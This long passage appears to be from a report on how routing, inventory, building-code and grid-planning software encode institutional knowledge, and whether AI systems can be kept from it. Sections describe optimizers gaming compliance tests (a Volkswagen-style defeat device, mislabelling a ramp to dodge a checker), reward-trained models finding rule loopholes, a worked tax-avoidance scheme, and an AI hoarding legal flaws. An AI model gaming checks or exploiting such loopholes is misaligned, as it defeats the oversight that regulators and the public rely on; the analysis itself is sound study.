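In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held a competition, the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, to capture some of this knowledge. Merchán, Arora and colleagues (2022) describe the data in *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge*. The data cover 9,184 routes that drivers followed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. Competitors received 6,112 routes to learn from, and the organizers kept 3,072 for scoring. Each route came with its depot, approximate coordinates for the stops, travel times, package sizes, any delivery windows and the order in which the driver made the stops. Amazon rated the routes as low, medium or high quality and used only high-quality ones for scoring.

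Entries had to predict the order of stops that an experienced driver had chosen, which reflected any tacit knowledge (skill that nobody has written down) the driver had used. Finding a faster route earned no credit. The score combined the difference between the predicted and actual order with a measure that also used travel times, and a perfect match scored zero.

Cook, Held and Helsgaun won. They later improved their program and reported what each kind of constraint contributed on the 1,107 test routes:

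| How the program orders the stops | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.915 |
| By the shortest travel time | 0.070 |
| Also finishing each zone before starting the next | 0.049 |
| Also copying the order of zones from a similar past route | 0.033 |
| Also following patterns in the zone labels | 0.020 |
| By the driver's actual order of zones, which is unknown for a new route | 0.005 |

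The zones are small planning areas that Amazon defines, with about seven stops each on a typical route. The program predicts their order by finding a past route from the same depot with many of the same zones. The zone labels helped because drivers tend to visit zones in a regular pattern, such as A-2.1D, A-2.2D, A-2.3D and then back through A-2.3C, A-2.2C and A-2.1C.

This list contains nothing about parking or traffic. The program reproduces some of the effects of the drivers' knowledge without containing their reasons.

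The labels also illustrate a problem for developers who want to restrict a system. Amazon removed personal information and blurred the coordinates before releasing the data, but the labels still revealed part of its planning scheme. Random codes would have hidden the pattern while showing which stops belonged together.

Customers' delivery windows mattered less than one might expect. Only about 8% of packages in the training data had one, and the drivers missed 647 windows on the test routes. When Cook and colleagues constrained their best program to meet the windows, its routes became less like the drivers'.

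Fairly simple methods did well. The winning entry scored 0.0248 on the hidden routes, ahead of 0.0353 and 0.0391 for the next two teams. *Data-driven Vehicle Routing in Last Mile Delivery* (Arslan and Abay, 2021) describes the third-placed entry, which also used rules. *Learning from Drivers to Tackle the Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that learned the probabilities of different zone orders from past routes and scored 0.0374. *Amazon Last-Mile Delivery Trajectory Prediction Using Hierarchical TSP with Customized Cost Matrix* (2023) reports that the team's machine-learning models could not beat simpler methods with only about 6,000 routes to learn from.

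Some of the institutional knowledge these programs learned may come from Amazon's planning process rather than from drivers' tacit knowledge. Amazon's software proposes a route and the driver then adjusts it, but the data don't include the proposals. *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery* (2023) deals with this by assuming that the planned order of zones was the quickest one. Cook and colleagues say they can't tell how far their program recovered the drivers' behaviour rather than the planning process.

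By this measure, travel times and mathematics alone accounted for more than 90% of the improvement over a random order. The score doesn't measure whether a driver could use the route, so it isn't enough to conclude that a route planner can do without institutional knowledge.

### UPS and its unwritten rules

The delivery company UPS uses a routing system called ORION (On Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) to set the order of stops for 55,000 American drivers. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written by UPS employees, describes how the first version failed. It looked for the cheapest route that met the promised delivery times, and it did well in the laboratory. But after following its routes by car for several months, the team concluded that UPS drivers could not use them.

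There were several reasons:

- The routes changed so much from day to day that packages were no longer loaded in roughly the order of delivery, and drivers would have had to search for them.
- The program scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting packages from them.
- Drivers had learned regular patterns that kept them away from schools at the end of the school day, and the program had no such pattern.
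- The map put some customers in the wrong place and gave inaccurate travel times.

The team then had twelve months to show that the project worked, or it would close. UPS had been delivering packages for about a century but had few rules defining a good route. To discover those rules, the team spent months building routes by hand, at first for a single driver's round in Lancaster, Pennsylvania. Supply & Demand Chain Executive, a trade magazine, reports that UPS also challenged senior drivers to "beat the computer", which helped identify more business rules.

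The most useful discovery was something UPS already had. For decades its engineers had drawn up a "base route" through every street in an area, which drivers roughly followed. The team used it to keep ORION's routes consistent. In simplified form, the program now minimizes

travel cost + waiting cost + penalties for lateness + penalties for serving customers unusually early or late in the route

The last term comes from delivery records. If a customer has been anywhere from third to tenth on the route, the program receives the numbers 3 and 10, and putting that customer twelfth adds a penalty of two units. The program also penalizes left turns and zigzags across busy streets, because they cause accidents. ORION also takes union rules into account, according to FreightWaves, another trade publication.

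Correcting the maps was a large part of the work. UPS bought a commercial map and improved it with location data from its vans and its drivers' handheld computers. The team first estimated that preparing one route would take one person 17 days, which made the project hard to justify. Better tools reduced this to six days. With one route per driver, six days per route still adds up to 330,000 days of work. At the time of the 2017 account, 700 people were working full time on deployment.

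ORION cost about $295 million, and UPS says it had saved $320 million by December 2015. The company expected savings of $300–400 million a year at full deployment, mainly from driving 100 million fewer miles, or about seven miles per driver per working day. A UPS finance group with no stake in the project checked the figures, but this was not an independent evaluation.

UPS's experience is good evidence that a practical route planner needs institutional knowledge, but it shows little about how much any particular fact helps, because UPS changed the program, the maps and its working practices together. Some of what the company thought it knew was also wrong. During a demonstration ride in 2007, a vice president asked whether UPS had spent years telling drivers to do the wrong thing and rewarding them for it.

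ORION still lacks some of the information it needs. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can do better than the program. In Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, Levis says that people and technology together do better than either alone. For example, a driver who is ahead of schedule may decide to make an extra stop. The driver, as implementer, supplies missing facts on the spot, so the program can work with less information. UPS later announced a version that updates directions during the day, which puts more live information into the system.

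### Deciding what to order

Inventory programs decide how much of each product to buy, and when. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, trained one for Amazon. Its inputs include past demand, page views, the time to the next public holiday, the product's brand and description, its price and cost, and the stock on hand or on the way. Its output is the number of units to order. The reward in each period is

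price × units sold − unit cost × units ordered

The program learned by replaying two years of weekly records. Those records understated demand whenever a product was out of stock, so the researchers used page views to estimate the lost sales. For example, if 5% of views normally lead to a sale, 400 views of an unavailable product count as 20 lost sales.

Replaying past data is a valid test of the program only if its orders wouldn't have changed those data. Madeka and colleagues therefore assume that its orders don't affect demand, prices, costs or lead times (the delays between ordering and delivery). They also assume that suppliers always deliver the full amount ordered.

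Amazon then tested the program on 10,000 products for 26 weeks, randomly assigning each product to the new program or the existing system. The new program reduced inventory by about 12%, plus or minus 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. Random assignment makes this the most reliable figure among the systems discussed here. *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025) extends Amazon's approach to problems such as perishable goods and buying from two suppliers.

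The Chinese company Alibaba uses a similar program for all the products it sells directly on Tmall, its online marketplace. By October 2025 the program covered more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. According to *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026), its inputs include the supplier, lead time, profit margin, upcoming promotions and social media trends. An earlier version needed separate models for different groups of products, partly because merchants differed in delivery times, restocking frequency and minimum orders. The newer version uses a single model that takes these differences as inputs.

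Alibaba also built some textbook theory into the program. Instead of choosing an order directly, the program chooses a target level of stock and then orders

the larger of zero and (target − stock on hand or on the way)

A second rule ties the target to past and forecast demand. In one offline test, the same learning method without the two rules had products out of stock on a larger share of days, by 10 percentage points, and held stock about six days longer. The researchers tried only ten settings for each version, and more trials might have narrowed the gap. This is still a useful example of general theory improving a system that already had many specific facts.

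The results in use are harder to interpret. In a July 2024 pilot, products' time in stock fell by 9.5 days more than it did for comparable imports, and stockouts also fell slightly. But Alibaba had picked products with serious inventory problems, which might have improved anyway. After a much larger rollout in April 2025, Xie and colleagues compared the results with a simulation of the old system. Time in stock was one day shorter for imported products and two days shorter for domestic ones, with no clear difference in stockouts. Alibaba estimates the savings in capital costs at about 13.3 million yuan a year.

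### The form that the knowledge takes

These systems contain a lot of institutional knowledge, but mostly as numbers and labels. The gains in the table come from whole systems unless otherwise noted.

| Knowledge | Form in the system | Documented gain |
|---|---|---|
| Local driving practice | Zones, their labels and past routes in the Amazon challenge; usual positions of customers in ORION | Score improved from 0.070 to 0.020 in the challenge, which measures likeness to drivers and not efficiency |
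| Labour and safety rules | Extra cost for risky turns in ORION; the form of the union rules is unpublished | UPS expected $300–400 million a year from ORION as a whole |
| Lead times | Random delays in Amazon's simulation; an input at Alibaba | 12% less inventory at Amazon; stock times one or two days shorter at Alibaba |
| Supplier reliability | Full delivery assumed in Amazon's simulation; the supplier is an input at Alibaba | No separate measurement |
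| Contract terms | Purchase costs and intervals between orders | No separate measurement |
| Customs rules | No input of their own in the published descriptions; delays and duties could enter through lead times and costs | No separate measurement |

Contracts and customs rules are written as text, so a program that takes only numbers can't use them until somebody converts them. Agents built on language models can read the text directly, which is one attraction of using them for planning and for negotiating with suppliers. For example, an agent can find a late delivery penalty in a contract and write to the supplier to ask for it.

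Unlike an inventory program, a negotiating agent has to judge what the supplier wants and what it will do if refused, for example when choosing between asking for a 5% discount and asking for faster delivery. General-purpose models learn a good deal about bargaining in pretraining, and the company's files supply the particular facts, so keeping such an agent ignorant of institutions would defeat its purpose. The simulated vending businesses, in which language models did worse than a rule-based stock program, are a reason for caution about assuming that such an agent buys better. A trial that randomly assigned purchases to agents and human buyers, similar to Amazon's randomized comparison of its two inventory systems, would be much more informative than a vendor's report of its customers' savings.

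### Forecasting a supplier and controlling one

A program can predict a supplier's behaviour well without being able to predict the effect of a change in orders. Suppose a supplier is late with 5% of deliveries for most of the year and 30% in December, when the retailer also doubles its orders. A forecasting program given only order sizes will learn that double orders are late 30% of the time. Its forecasts will work as long as the retailer keeps ordering the same way, but if the retailer halves its December order, the program will predict 5% when the real figure is still 30%, because the season causes the delays, not the order size.

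Amazon's inventory program has a more basic limitation, which comes from a simulation in which an order for a supplier's entire output arrives as quickly, and at the same unit price, as an order for one box. The program can't learn from this that a large buyer can push down a supplier's price or leave competitors without stock. It also can't represent who owns the supplier. It falls well short of strategic awareness, even though it holds detailed data about thousands of products.

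That limit comes from how the researchers set up the problem, and other systems don't share it. *Closing the Loop* (2025) describes a learning agent that controls both inventory and product recommendations. It adjusts its recommendations to the level of stock, apparently to smooth out demand. Because its recommendations affect customers, the agent has learned something about how they respond. A purchasing program that could vary its offers might similarly learn which suppliers make concessions under pressure.

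A system that can't assess what control would be worth may still help someone else do so. Suppose a retailer buys two products, each from a single supplier that normally delivers within seven days. It sells 100 units a day of the first at a profit of $20 each, and 10 units a day of the second at a profit of $500 each. An analyst reruns the simulation with both lead times increased to 27 days. If there is no spare stock and customers won't wait, the first delay costs the retailer $40,000 in lost profit and the second costs $100,000. The second supplier is therefore the more important chokepoint, although it ships a tenth as many units.

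The analyst still needs to know whether the retailer could switch suppliers, whether the second supplier is for sale and whether a competition authority would object. A language model with access to the simulation might be able to search for those answers. Neither system would have to contain all the relevant knowledge, which is the problem Drexler identified with combining narrow specialists. Developers could make such a combination harder by having the inventory program accept only real, current inputs, but then the retailer couldn't use it to prepare for a late delivery.

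## Codes, standards and permits in engineering software

Someone designing a railway station has less choice than Amazon and UPS had about which facts their programs use, because the design has to comply with building codes, safety standards and permit conditions. Most of these are text, and a design program can use them only after somebody has turned them into numbers and comparisons.

### From a clause to an inequality

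The International Building Code, a model code on which most American states base their own, limits the slope of ramps on escape routes to one unit of height for every 12 of length. Other pedestrian ramps may rise one in eight. A single run may not rise more than 30 inches (0.762 metres) before a level landing. If h is the height of a run and l its horizontal length, both in metres, the clauses become

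12h − l ≤ 0 (ramps on an escape route)
8h − l ≤ 0 (other pedestrian ramps)
h ≤ 0.762 (all ramps)

A design optimizer can use constraints in this form. Suppose the entrance to one of the new city's transit stations is 1.5 metres above the street. The ramp needs two runs with a landing between them. The sloping parts must total at least 18 metres in length if the ramp is on an escape route, and 12 metres if it isn't.

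Software can check this arithmetic instantly, but someone still has to decide whether the ramp is on an escape route, which depends on where people would go in a fire. That decision changes the land needed by six metres. Someone also has to decide where to measure the slope of a curved ramp, because it is steeper along the inner edge. The code allows a building official to approve a different design that meets the intent of the rules and is at least as safe, so a slightly steeper ramp might be legal. Software that applies only the inequality would still reject that ramp, because the inequality doesn't account for the purpose of the rule or the official's discretion.

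### How well software checks a code

Commercial programs can check building models against rules, but a specialist has to encode each rule first. In *ARCHER*, Anand, Tan and colleagues (2026) at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority had language models write the checking programs instead. They used ten requirements from real codes of practice, which experts first rewrote as unambiguous logic in plain text. The experts also labelled the relevant parts of two building models as passing, failing, exempt, incompletely modelled or in need of a manual check.

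One AI agent then planned the checking program, another wrote it, and a third tested it on the first building and reported the errors, for up to 30 rounds. The finished program had to label the second building, which the agents hadn't seen. On average across four language models, it agreed with the experts on 85% of the relevant parts, compared with 47% when a single agent wrote the program without either building. The best model, GPT-5.5, reached about 98% for $4.59 per requirement, while the weakest reached barely half that accuracy. These scores are for the best version from each run, so they may be slightly high.

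The experts had already done most of the legal interpretation. Anand and colleagues note that even a simple rule about dimensions can be read in several plausible ways, depending on how the building model represents the object.

Language models are less reliable when they interpret a code themselves. *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Hong Kong's fire code. The best model answered 90% of 400 multiple-choice questions correctly, and the worst 66%. Most did worse when the question didn't mention Hong Kong. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 86% to 81%.

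Architects and fire engineers also graded some of the models' answers to open questions, and the average accuracy scores were only about 57 to 65 out of 100. An answer that left out critical information scored 60, and one with invented content scored 30. Newer models would probably do better, and a length limit may have lowered some scores. But Qiu and colleagues also dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the graders disagreed too much, although two experts had approved each question beforehand. If practising professionals can't agree on whether an answer complies with the code, it is hard to see how anyone could write an inequality that settles it.

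Benchmarks can miss this kind of disagreement. *AEC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on construction documents, mostly by checking for particular keywords or structured outputs, and acknowledges that this may not capture engineers' judgement.

### Drafting licences and permits

A design that meets every rule still needs permission, and getting it can involve writing thousands of pages. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy reported a test of Gordian, a program from the start-up Everstar. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*, the department's team used AI to turn a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, which normally takes a team four to six weeks. *DOE Demonstrates AI Tool to Accelerate Nuclear Reactor Licensing* (Smith, 2026) describes the output more cautiously, as a draft of sections equivalent to an application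 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with a list of what was still missing.

*U.S. Leverages AI to Make Nuclear Licensing More Accurate and Efficient*, published by Tomorrow's World Today, reports that a human specialist found the draft met professional standards. This is encouraging, but it was only one document, and the department was describing its own project. The engineers had already finished the safety analysis when Gordian started.

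Major federal projects in the United States often need an environmental impact statement under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and OpenAI tested whether AI coding agents could draft parts of these statements. Their benchmark has 102 cases from real statements by 19 agencies, according to the laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks*. The laboratory calls the results promising and says the systems still need human oversight.

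The same team has since expanded its database to 188,000 past review documents. It also released a toolkit that retrieves live federal data on legal jurisdiction, water and wildlife habitat, according to ExecutiveGov's *PNNL PermitAI Releases 2 Environmental Review Data Tools*. An agent with this toolkit doesn't need to know in advance which agency is responsible for a river, because it can look that up while drafting.

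### The rule, the test and the authority

An AI system in engineering software may learn what a rule requires, how compliance is measured, and how the authority responds to a submitted design. These can change separately and give the system different opportunities.

| Case | Content of the rule | Test of compliance | Behaviour of the authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | Maximum slope | A program compares two dimensions in the building model | Whether the official approves exceptions |
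| Reactor | Safety requirements | The evidence that the regulator accepts | Which parts of an application reviewers question |
| Diesel car | Limit on nitrogen oxides | A laboratory test | Whether anyone also measures cars on the road |
| Tax return | The tax owed | Records that support the return | Which returns the agency audits |

In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse data from the energy and defence departments' reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule* reports that the agency says applicants must still meet the same safety requirements and that it will still review each application independently. But the agency is also losing staff, and one of its commissioners told Congress that interns and fellows would replace its most experienced people. An applicant who knew which areas had lost experienced staff might guess which sections of an application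 would get less scrutiny.

Knowledge of an authority's behaviour can go out of date quickly. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told its reviewers to comment on other agencies' impact statements only where the EPA has statutory authority, according to National Law Review's *What You Should Know About EPA’s Recent Actions* (2026). The White House council that had long regulated these statements rescinded its rules in 2025. National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026) adds that courts have become more deferential to agencies since a 2025 Supreme Court decision. A model trained on older documents would therefore predict objections that reviewers and judges may no longer raise.

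### Volkswagen's emissions software

In 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of programming diesel cars to recognize an emissions test. The software used signals such as speed, air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers in a laboratory. The car ran its emissions controls fully only during a test. Running them less on the road improved performance but produced up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on the road.

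Human engineers wrote that software deliberately. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021), the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that an AI system instructed to maximize performance and pass the test could arrive at the same design without any concept of cheating.

Suppose full emissions controls use 4% more fuel and cut emissions from 40 units to the legal limit of 1. An optimizer that has to choose one setting for all conditions will leave the controls on despite the extra fuel use. If it can choose separate settings for when the steering wheel is moving and when it is still, it will turn the controls on only when the wheel is still. The car then passes the test and avoids nearly all of the extra fuel use on the road.

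To find this design, the optimizer needs a signal that differs between the test and the road, and a score that depends on the test. It doesn't need information about regulators, courts or car buyers. This counts against reading the enabling claim as saying that institutional knowledge is necessary, since the design would give its owner an unfair advantage even if the optimizer had none. Withholding the purpose of the test wouldn't prevent this, and it would make the system less able to warn anyone that the design defeats that purpose.

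The same thing could happen with the station ramp. If a checking program finds ramps by their label in the building model, an optimizer rewarded for passing could label the ramp as a sloping floor, and the program would never check its slope. Developers can make this harder by not letting the optimizer control labels, or by measuring the design in a way it wasn't trained on, as the researchers in West Virginia did with the cars.

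### Looking for loopholes

Schneier applies the same reasoning to law. He compares a tax code to a computer program that takes someone's finances as input and returns the tax owed. Both have bugs, and a loophole is a bug that somebody can exploit while following the rules. Tax lawyers already look for loopholes by hand. He expects AI systems to find loopholes, perhaps thousands, wherever many rules interact, and to find them much faster than legislatures can close them.

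Schneier also argued that to search for loopholes, a system needs the rules in a form it can process, a goal and some feedback on how well it is doing. Simulated electricity markets give learning bidders all three, but most human institutions are too ambiguous to do so. He expected financial rules to be the most vulnerable because people design them to be calculable, and he thought ambiguity would protect much of the rest for some time.

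Language models can work with ambiguous text, so ambiguity now looks like a weaker protection than it did in 2021. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) assembled 36 known American tax schemes. For each scheme, they gave two models the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert judged that 18 of the 72 answers would work.

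One of these appears to be new. Suppose a taxpayer owns 80% of a fund that holds two opposite bets, one down by $100 and the other up by $100. The fund sells the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a loss of $80. Other investors then put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 20%. When the fund sells the winning bet later in the same tax year, the taxpayer reports a gain of only $20. The timing avoids Congress's restrictions on such pairs of bets.

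The models were much worse at recognizing schemes that would fail. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme to make it unworkable, Claude 4 still judged 20 of the 36 potentially viable. A system that searched for loopholes by itself would therefore produce many worthless ones, and an expert would have to sort through them.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would find loopholes without being asked to. They reconstructed 32 real sets of rules without the amendments that had closed known loopholes. They then rewarded a language model for plans that scored well under those rules, while another model simulated the results. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a rule against it, which pushed the model to find another. The model found 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments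 had closed.

However, sampling many plans from the model without further training found 54%, so most of the ability was there before the rewards. Some of it could be memory. For instance, the plan for cheap air travel includes booking in a browser's private mode, a familiar travel tip.

Liu and colleagues also had a model write artificial rules with planted loopholes and then move them to invented worlds. In those worlds, repeated sampling found 61% of the planted loopholes and reward training found 52%. Memory of particular loopholes is a poor explanation for this result, because the model could not have read about these rules. Its general knowledge of how such rules tend to fail, together with the text of the rules, was apparently enough to find many of the loopholes, at least in a simulation with an AI judge.

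*Legal Zero-Days* (2025) argues that an AI system could collect serious legal flaws and use them when disruption would help it most. The experiments fall well short of showing this. A regulator or court could still reject a plan that scores well in a simulation, and American courts can disallow a transaction with no economic purpose beyond saving tax, even if it follows the wording of the law. Whoever uses a tax scheme must also be eligible for it. One known scheme requires a foreign owner of an asset that has lost most of its value, which an AI system can't supply by reasoning.

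Formal methods avoid the unreliable judgement of language models, but somebody has to translate the law into formal rules first. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) describe a prototype that exposed a loophole in a case study. They found that even larger language models were not good enough at this translation, and consider this the main obstacle to wider use.

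Enforcement limits the value of finding a loophole, but gaps in enforcement can let legally wrong strategies succeed. Under American tax law, taxpayers can avoid penalties for a strategy they disclose if it has a "reasonable basis", even if it would lose in court. Blair-Stanek and colleagues note that taxpayers who use such strategies hope to escape an audit. Knowing how the tax agency chooses its audits could help these taxpayers more than further study of the tax code.

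Governments can use the same tools. Schneier suggests searching a bill for loopholes before it becomes law. He expects this to favour defenders in the long run, after a dangerous period in which old laws can still be exploited.

### Giving a designer only the rules

For clauses like the limit on ramps, developers can probably give a design system the rules without information about the institution behind them. Experts and a general-purpose language model could translate the law into inequalities, much as in the Singapore experiment, and pass only those to a restricted optimizer. The system designing the station would receive 12h − l ≤ 0, but not the name of the code it came from or of the body that enforces it. A human engineer would handle cases that need judgement, could apply for exceptions, and would have to sign the design.

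This would make some designs worse. A designer that doesn't know a rule's purpose can't propose another way to achieve that purpose, so it would always include the full 18 metres of ramp. The loss is small for one ramp but could be large for a reactor, where the best design may not fit rules that regulators wrote for older reactors.

Models can still find gaps in an institution's rules when the institution itself is hidden. The models in the invented worlds found loopholes without knowing of any real authority, and the emissions optimizer needed only the test to do the same. If engineers use the same inequalities to constrain a design and to approve it, the approval step won't catch mistakes in those inequalities, so they need at least one independent check.

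Permit applications are much harder to separate from knowledge of institutions, because preparing one requires knowing which agencies have jurisdiction, what they will want to know and who may object. Developers could give that work to a separate system and withhold its correspondence from the designer. If the authority wanted the tunnel further from a wetland, the designer would receive only a new minimum distance.

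## Planning systems for power, water and telecommunications

A program that plans a power grid can't be denied information about which parts are essential to the rest of the grid, because much of its job is to find those parts. A design program, by contrast, can keep a tunnel the right distance from a wetland without information about who protects the wetland.

A network planning model describes nodes and the links between them. In a power grid, the nodes are power stations, substations and places where customers draw electricity, and the links are lines and transformers. Each link has a capacity and electrical properties, and each node has a generation limit or a forecast of customer demand. Planners usually add costs and a list of possible additions, such as a second line beside an existing one.

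Programs perform three main calculations on such a model, as Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *GENCO*. Power flow calculates the voltages and flows that result from what each node supplies or uses. Optimal power flow finds the cheapest generator settings that keep everything within its limits. State estimation infers the grid's current state from a few measurements. To plan for failures, engineers repeat the calculations with parts of the network removed.

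### A reliability check on three lines

Suppose that three lines supply the new city's transit network and the districts around it, which together need 100 megawatts (MW). Operators can divide the flow among the lines however they like. The reliability check removes one line at a time and calculates

shortage = the larger of zero and (demand − remaining capacity)

| Line lost | Remaining capacity | Shortage |
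|---|---|---|
| A (50 MW) | 90 MW | 10 MW |
| B (50 MW) | 90 MW | 10 MW |
| C (40 MW) | 100 MW | 0 |

Engineers call this the N−1 check, because the grid has to keep working with any one of its N components missing. The check exists to find chokepoints, so it ranks the lines by the consequences of losing them, with A and B first and C last.

The engineers then use the results to decide what to build. Adding 10 MW to line C would cover the loss of either A or B, while strengthening A and B instead would take 10 MW on each. The cheapest improvement is therefore to line C, even though losing C does no harm, and the engineers would probably miss it if the program reported only A and B as problems.

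Real checks are much larger. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality*, the operator of the grid in 15 American states and Manitoba evaluates about 10,000 possible failures every few minutes. A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million possible pairs of failures, so planners have to choose which pairs to study.

The learning bidder in the simulated electricity market discovered by trial and error when buyers had no alternative to it, whereas a planning program calculates such dependencies on request. Developers can't withhold information about chokepoints from the program without making it useless. Like shadow prices, however, the ranking doesn't show who owns line A or how anyone could gain control of it.

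### Water, telecommunications and the links between networks

Water planners use similar models, in which the nodes are reservoirs, pumps, tanks and junctions and the links are pipes. The main difference is that water is easy to store. If the figures above were cubic metres an hour, losing pipe A would leave the city short by 10 cubic metres an hour, and a tank holding 60 cubic metres could cover the shortfall for six hours. Nobody would go without water if a crew repaired the pipe in that time, so planners need to know repair times as well as capacities.

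In a telecommunications network, equipment redirects traffic when a link fails, and a shortage of capacity may appear as slow connections before anything stops working. Planners also need to know where the cables run. Two cables that look independent on a network diagram may share a duct, so one digging accident can cut both. If lines A and B in the example shared a trench, the relevant shortage would be 60 MW instead of 10 MW.

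Networks also depend on one another. In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001) provide a framework for studying this. Rinaldi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of interdependency, which can overlap:

| Kind | What connects the networks | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Each needs something the other produces or delivers | A railway and a coal-fired power station |
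| Cyber | One needs information that arrives through the other | Computerized control of power grids and railway wagons |
| Geographic | Parts of both are close enough for one local event to affect them | A power line and a fibre-optic cable under the same bridge |
| Logical | Any other mechanism, such as human decisions | Cheap petrol, which brings holidaymakers onto the roads and causes congestion |

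The first three depend mostly on physical facts. Logical interdependency requires some understanding of how people respond to prices and rules, so it is the hardest to model without institutional knowledge.

The effects of a failure can spread widely. A National Academies publication describes a 1998 failure in a satellite's control system that disrupted radio, television, pagers and bank machines across North America. Two pager companies without backup systems lost $5.8 million.

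Such links give engineers a good reason to combine models, but the combination contains information that neither model has alone. Suppose operators handle the 10 MW shortage by cutting power to a district that happens to contain the city's water pumps. The power model shows that 10% of demand goes unmet, and the water model shows no broken pump or pipe. An engineer needs both models to see that the whole city will lose its water.

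### How much public maps give away

After the attacks of September 2001, American agencies removed some maps and databases from public view. In *Mapping the Risks* (2004), Baker, Lachman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, examined how much the remaining federal geospatial data could help an attacker. Geospatial data means maps and any other information tied to a location.

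RAND's press release *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004) describes a search of more than 5,000 US federal websites, which identified 465 programmes, offices and initiatives, at 30 agencies, that published geospatial data. From these, the researchers selected 629 datasets that seemed especially likely to contain something sensitive. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker. At most six datasets (fewer than 1%) looked both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and agencies had already withdrawn those. The researchers found no dataset that an attacker would need. They also identified more than 300 non-federal sources of similar information.

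RAND's explanation is that general locations are easy to find, but the detailed, current information a plan needs is scarce and mostly doesn't come from maps. In terms of the four levels of knowledge, public maps supplied public facts but few operational ones.

These counts are reassuring about ordinary maps, although they depend on the researchers' judgement of what would be useful. They are less reassuring about planning models, which combine sources to find chokepoints. RAND didn't assess what someone could learn by combining sources, and it made an explicit exception for data that reveal a chokepoint that isn't obvious or widely known, for instance in a power grid or telecommunications network.

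Part of RAND's reasoning also doesn't apply to restricted AI systems. The researchers discounted a dataset if an attacker could get the same information elsewhere, because withdrawing it would achieve little. A sealed system can't look elsewhere, so withholding even a freely available map from it could still work, provided that nothing else in its data reveals the same facts.

### The dispute over a dissertation

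Blumenfeld (2003) reported in the Washington Post on a dissertation that made the kind of combination RAND left out. Sean Gorman, a graduate student at George Mason University, had mapped the businesses and industrial sectors of the American economy together with the fibre-optic network that connects them. His professor had called the dissertation "tedious and unimportant", but after September 2001 government officials wanted to suppress it.

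Gorman had used public sources. A spokesman for the Department of Homeland Security told CNN (2003) that the danger arose when someone combined all the information in one report. Fox News' *Student Demonstrates That Some Information Is Too Much* reported that some security experts wanted the work burned or classified, but also quoted someone who doubted that the work was a playbook for terrorists. The radio interview published by WNYC Studios discussed whether the map should be public like other academic research.

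People who ran networks saw ordinary uses for such a map. In the mailing-list thread *Backbone Infrastructure and Secrecy* (2003), Adam Kujawski wrote that it would be very useful for finding companies that could carry his traffic, because he would know whom to ask for a quotation. In *Student dissertation or company press releases*, posted to the same list, Donelan (2003) welcomed the dissertation and contrasted the calls to restrict access to it with the publicity that government contractors sought for their own information-sharing portals.

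The dispute is poor evidence of how dangerous the map was, because people offered only opinions and nobody tested what a reader could do with the map. Gorman's work does show that one person with a laptop could assemble a national map from public pieces. CNN reported that some of the information had since gone offline, and that Gorman believed nobody could replicate his work. The time and patience needed to collect such information were presumably a large part of what protected it. AI agents that can read thousands of pages with little effort have weakened that protection, even if no single page has become more revealing.

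### Maps without physics

A map of the connections between stations may still be a poor guide to what would happen if a station failed. In *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010) compared abstract network measures with a physical simulation, using a standard 300-node test grid and 40 of the 136 control areas in the eastern North American grid.

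One abstract measure was connectivity loss:

C = 1 − average of (generators a node can still reach / all generators)

If there are four generators and every node can still reach three of them, C is 0.25. The simulation instead used a simplified version of the laws of electric current. After each failure it recalculated the flows, disconnected any seriously overloaded lines and repeated the process until nothing else failed. Its output was the amount of unmet demand.

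The two methods produced similar trends on average, but their results for individual cases matched poorly. The correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477 overall, so each accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. It ranged from 0.138 to 0.621, depending on how the researchers chose the failing nodes. Many failures with a connectivity loss below 10% led to very large blackouts. The two measures also gave different results for which kinds of node mattered most.

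The three lines show why. The city stays connected whichever line fails, so connectivity loss is zero in every case, but the shortage is 10 MW for two of the lines and nothing for the third. Even that calculation is too simple, because it assumes that operators can divide the flow freely. Current divides according to the electrical properties of the lines. If those are equal, each remaining line has to carry the same amount, and the limit on line C holds back the other line as well:

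| After losing line A | Power delivered | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Operators divide the flow freely | 90 MW | 10 MW |
| The flow divides equally, and operators cut demand in time | 80 MW | 20 MW |
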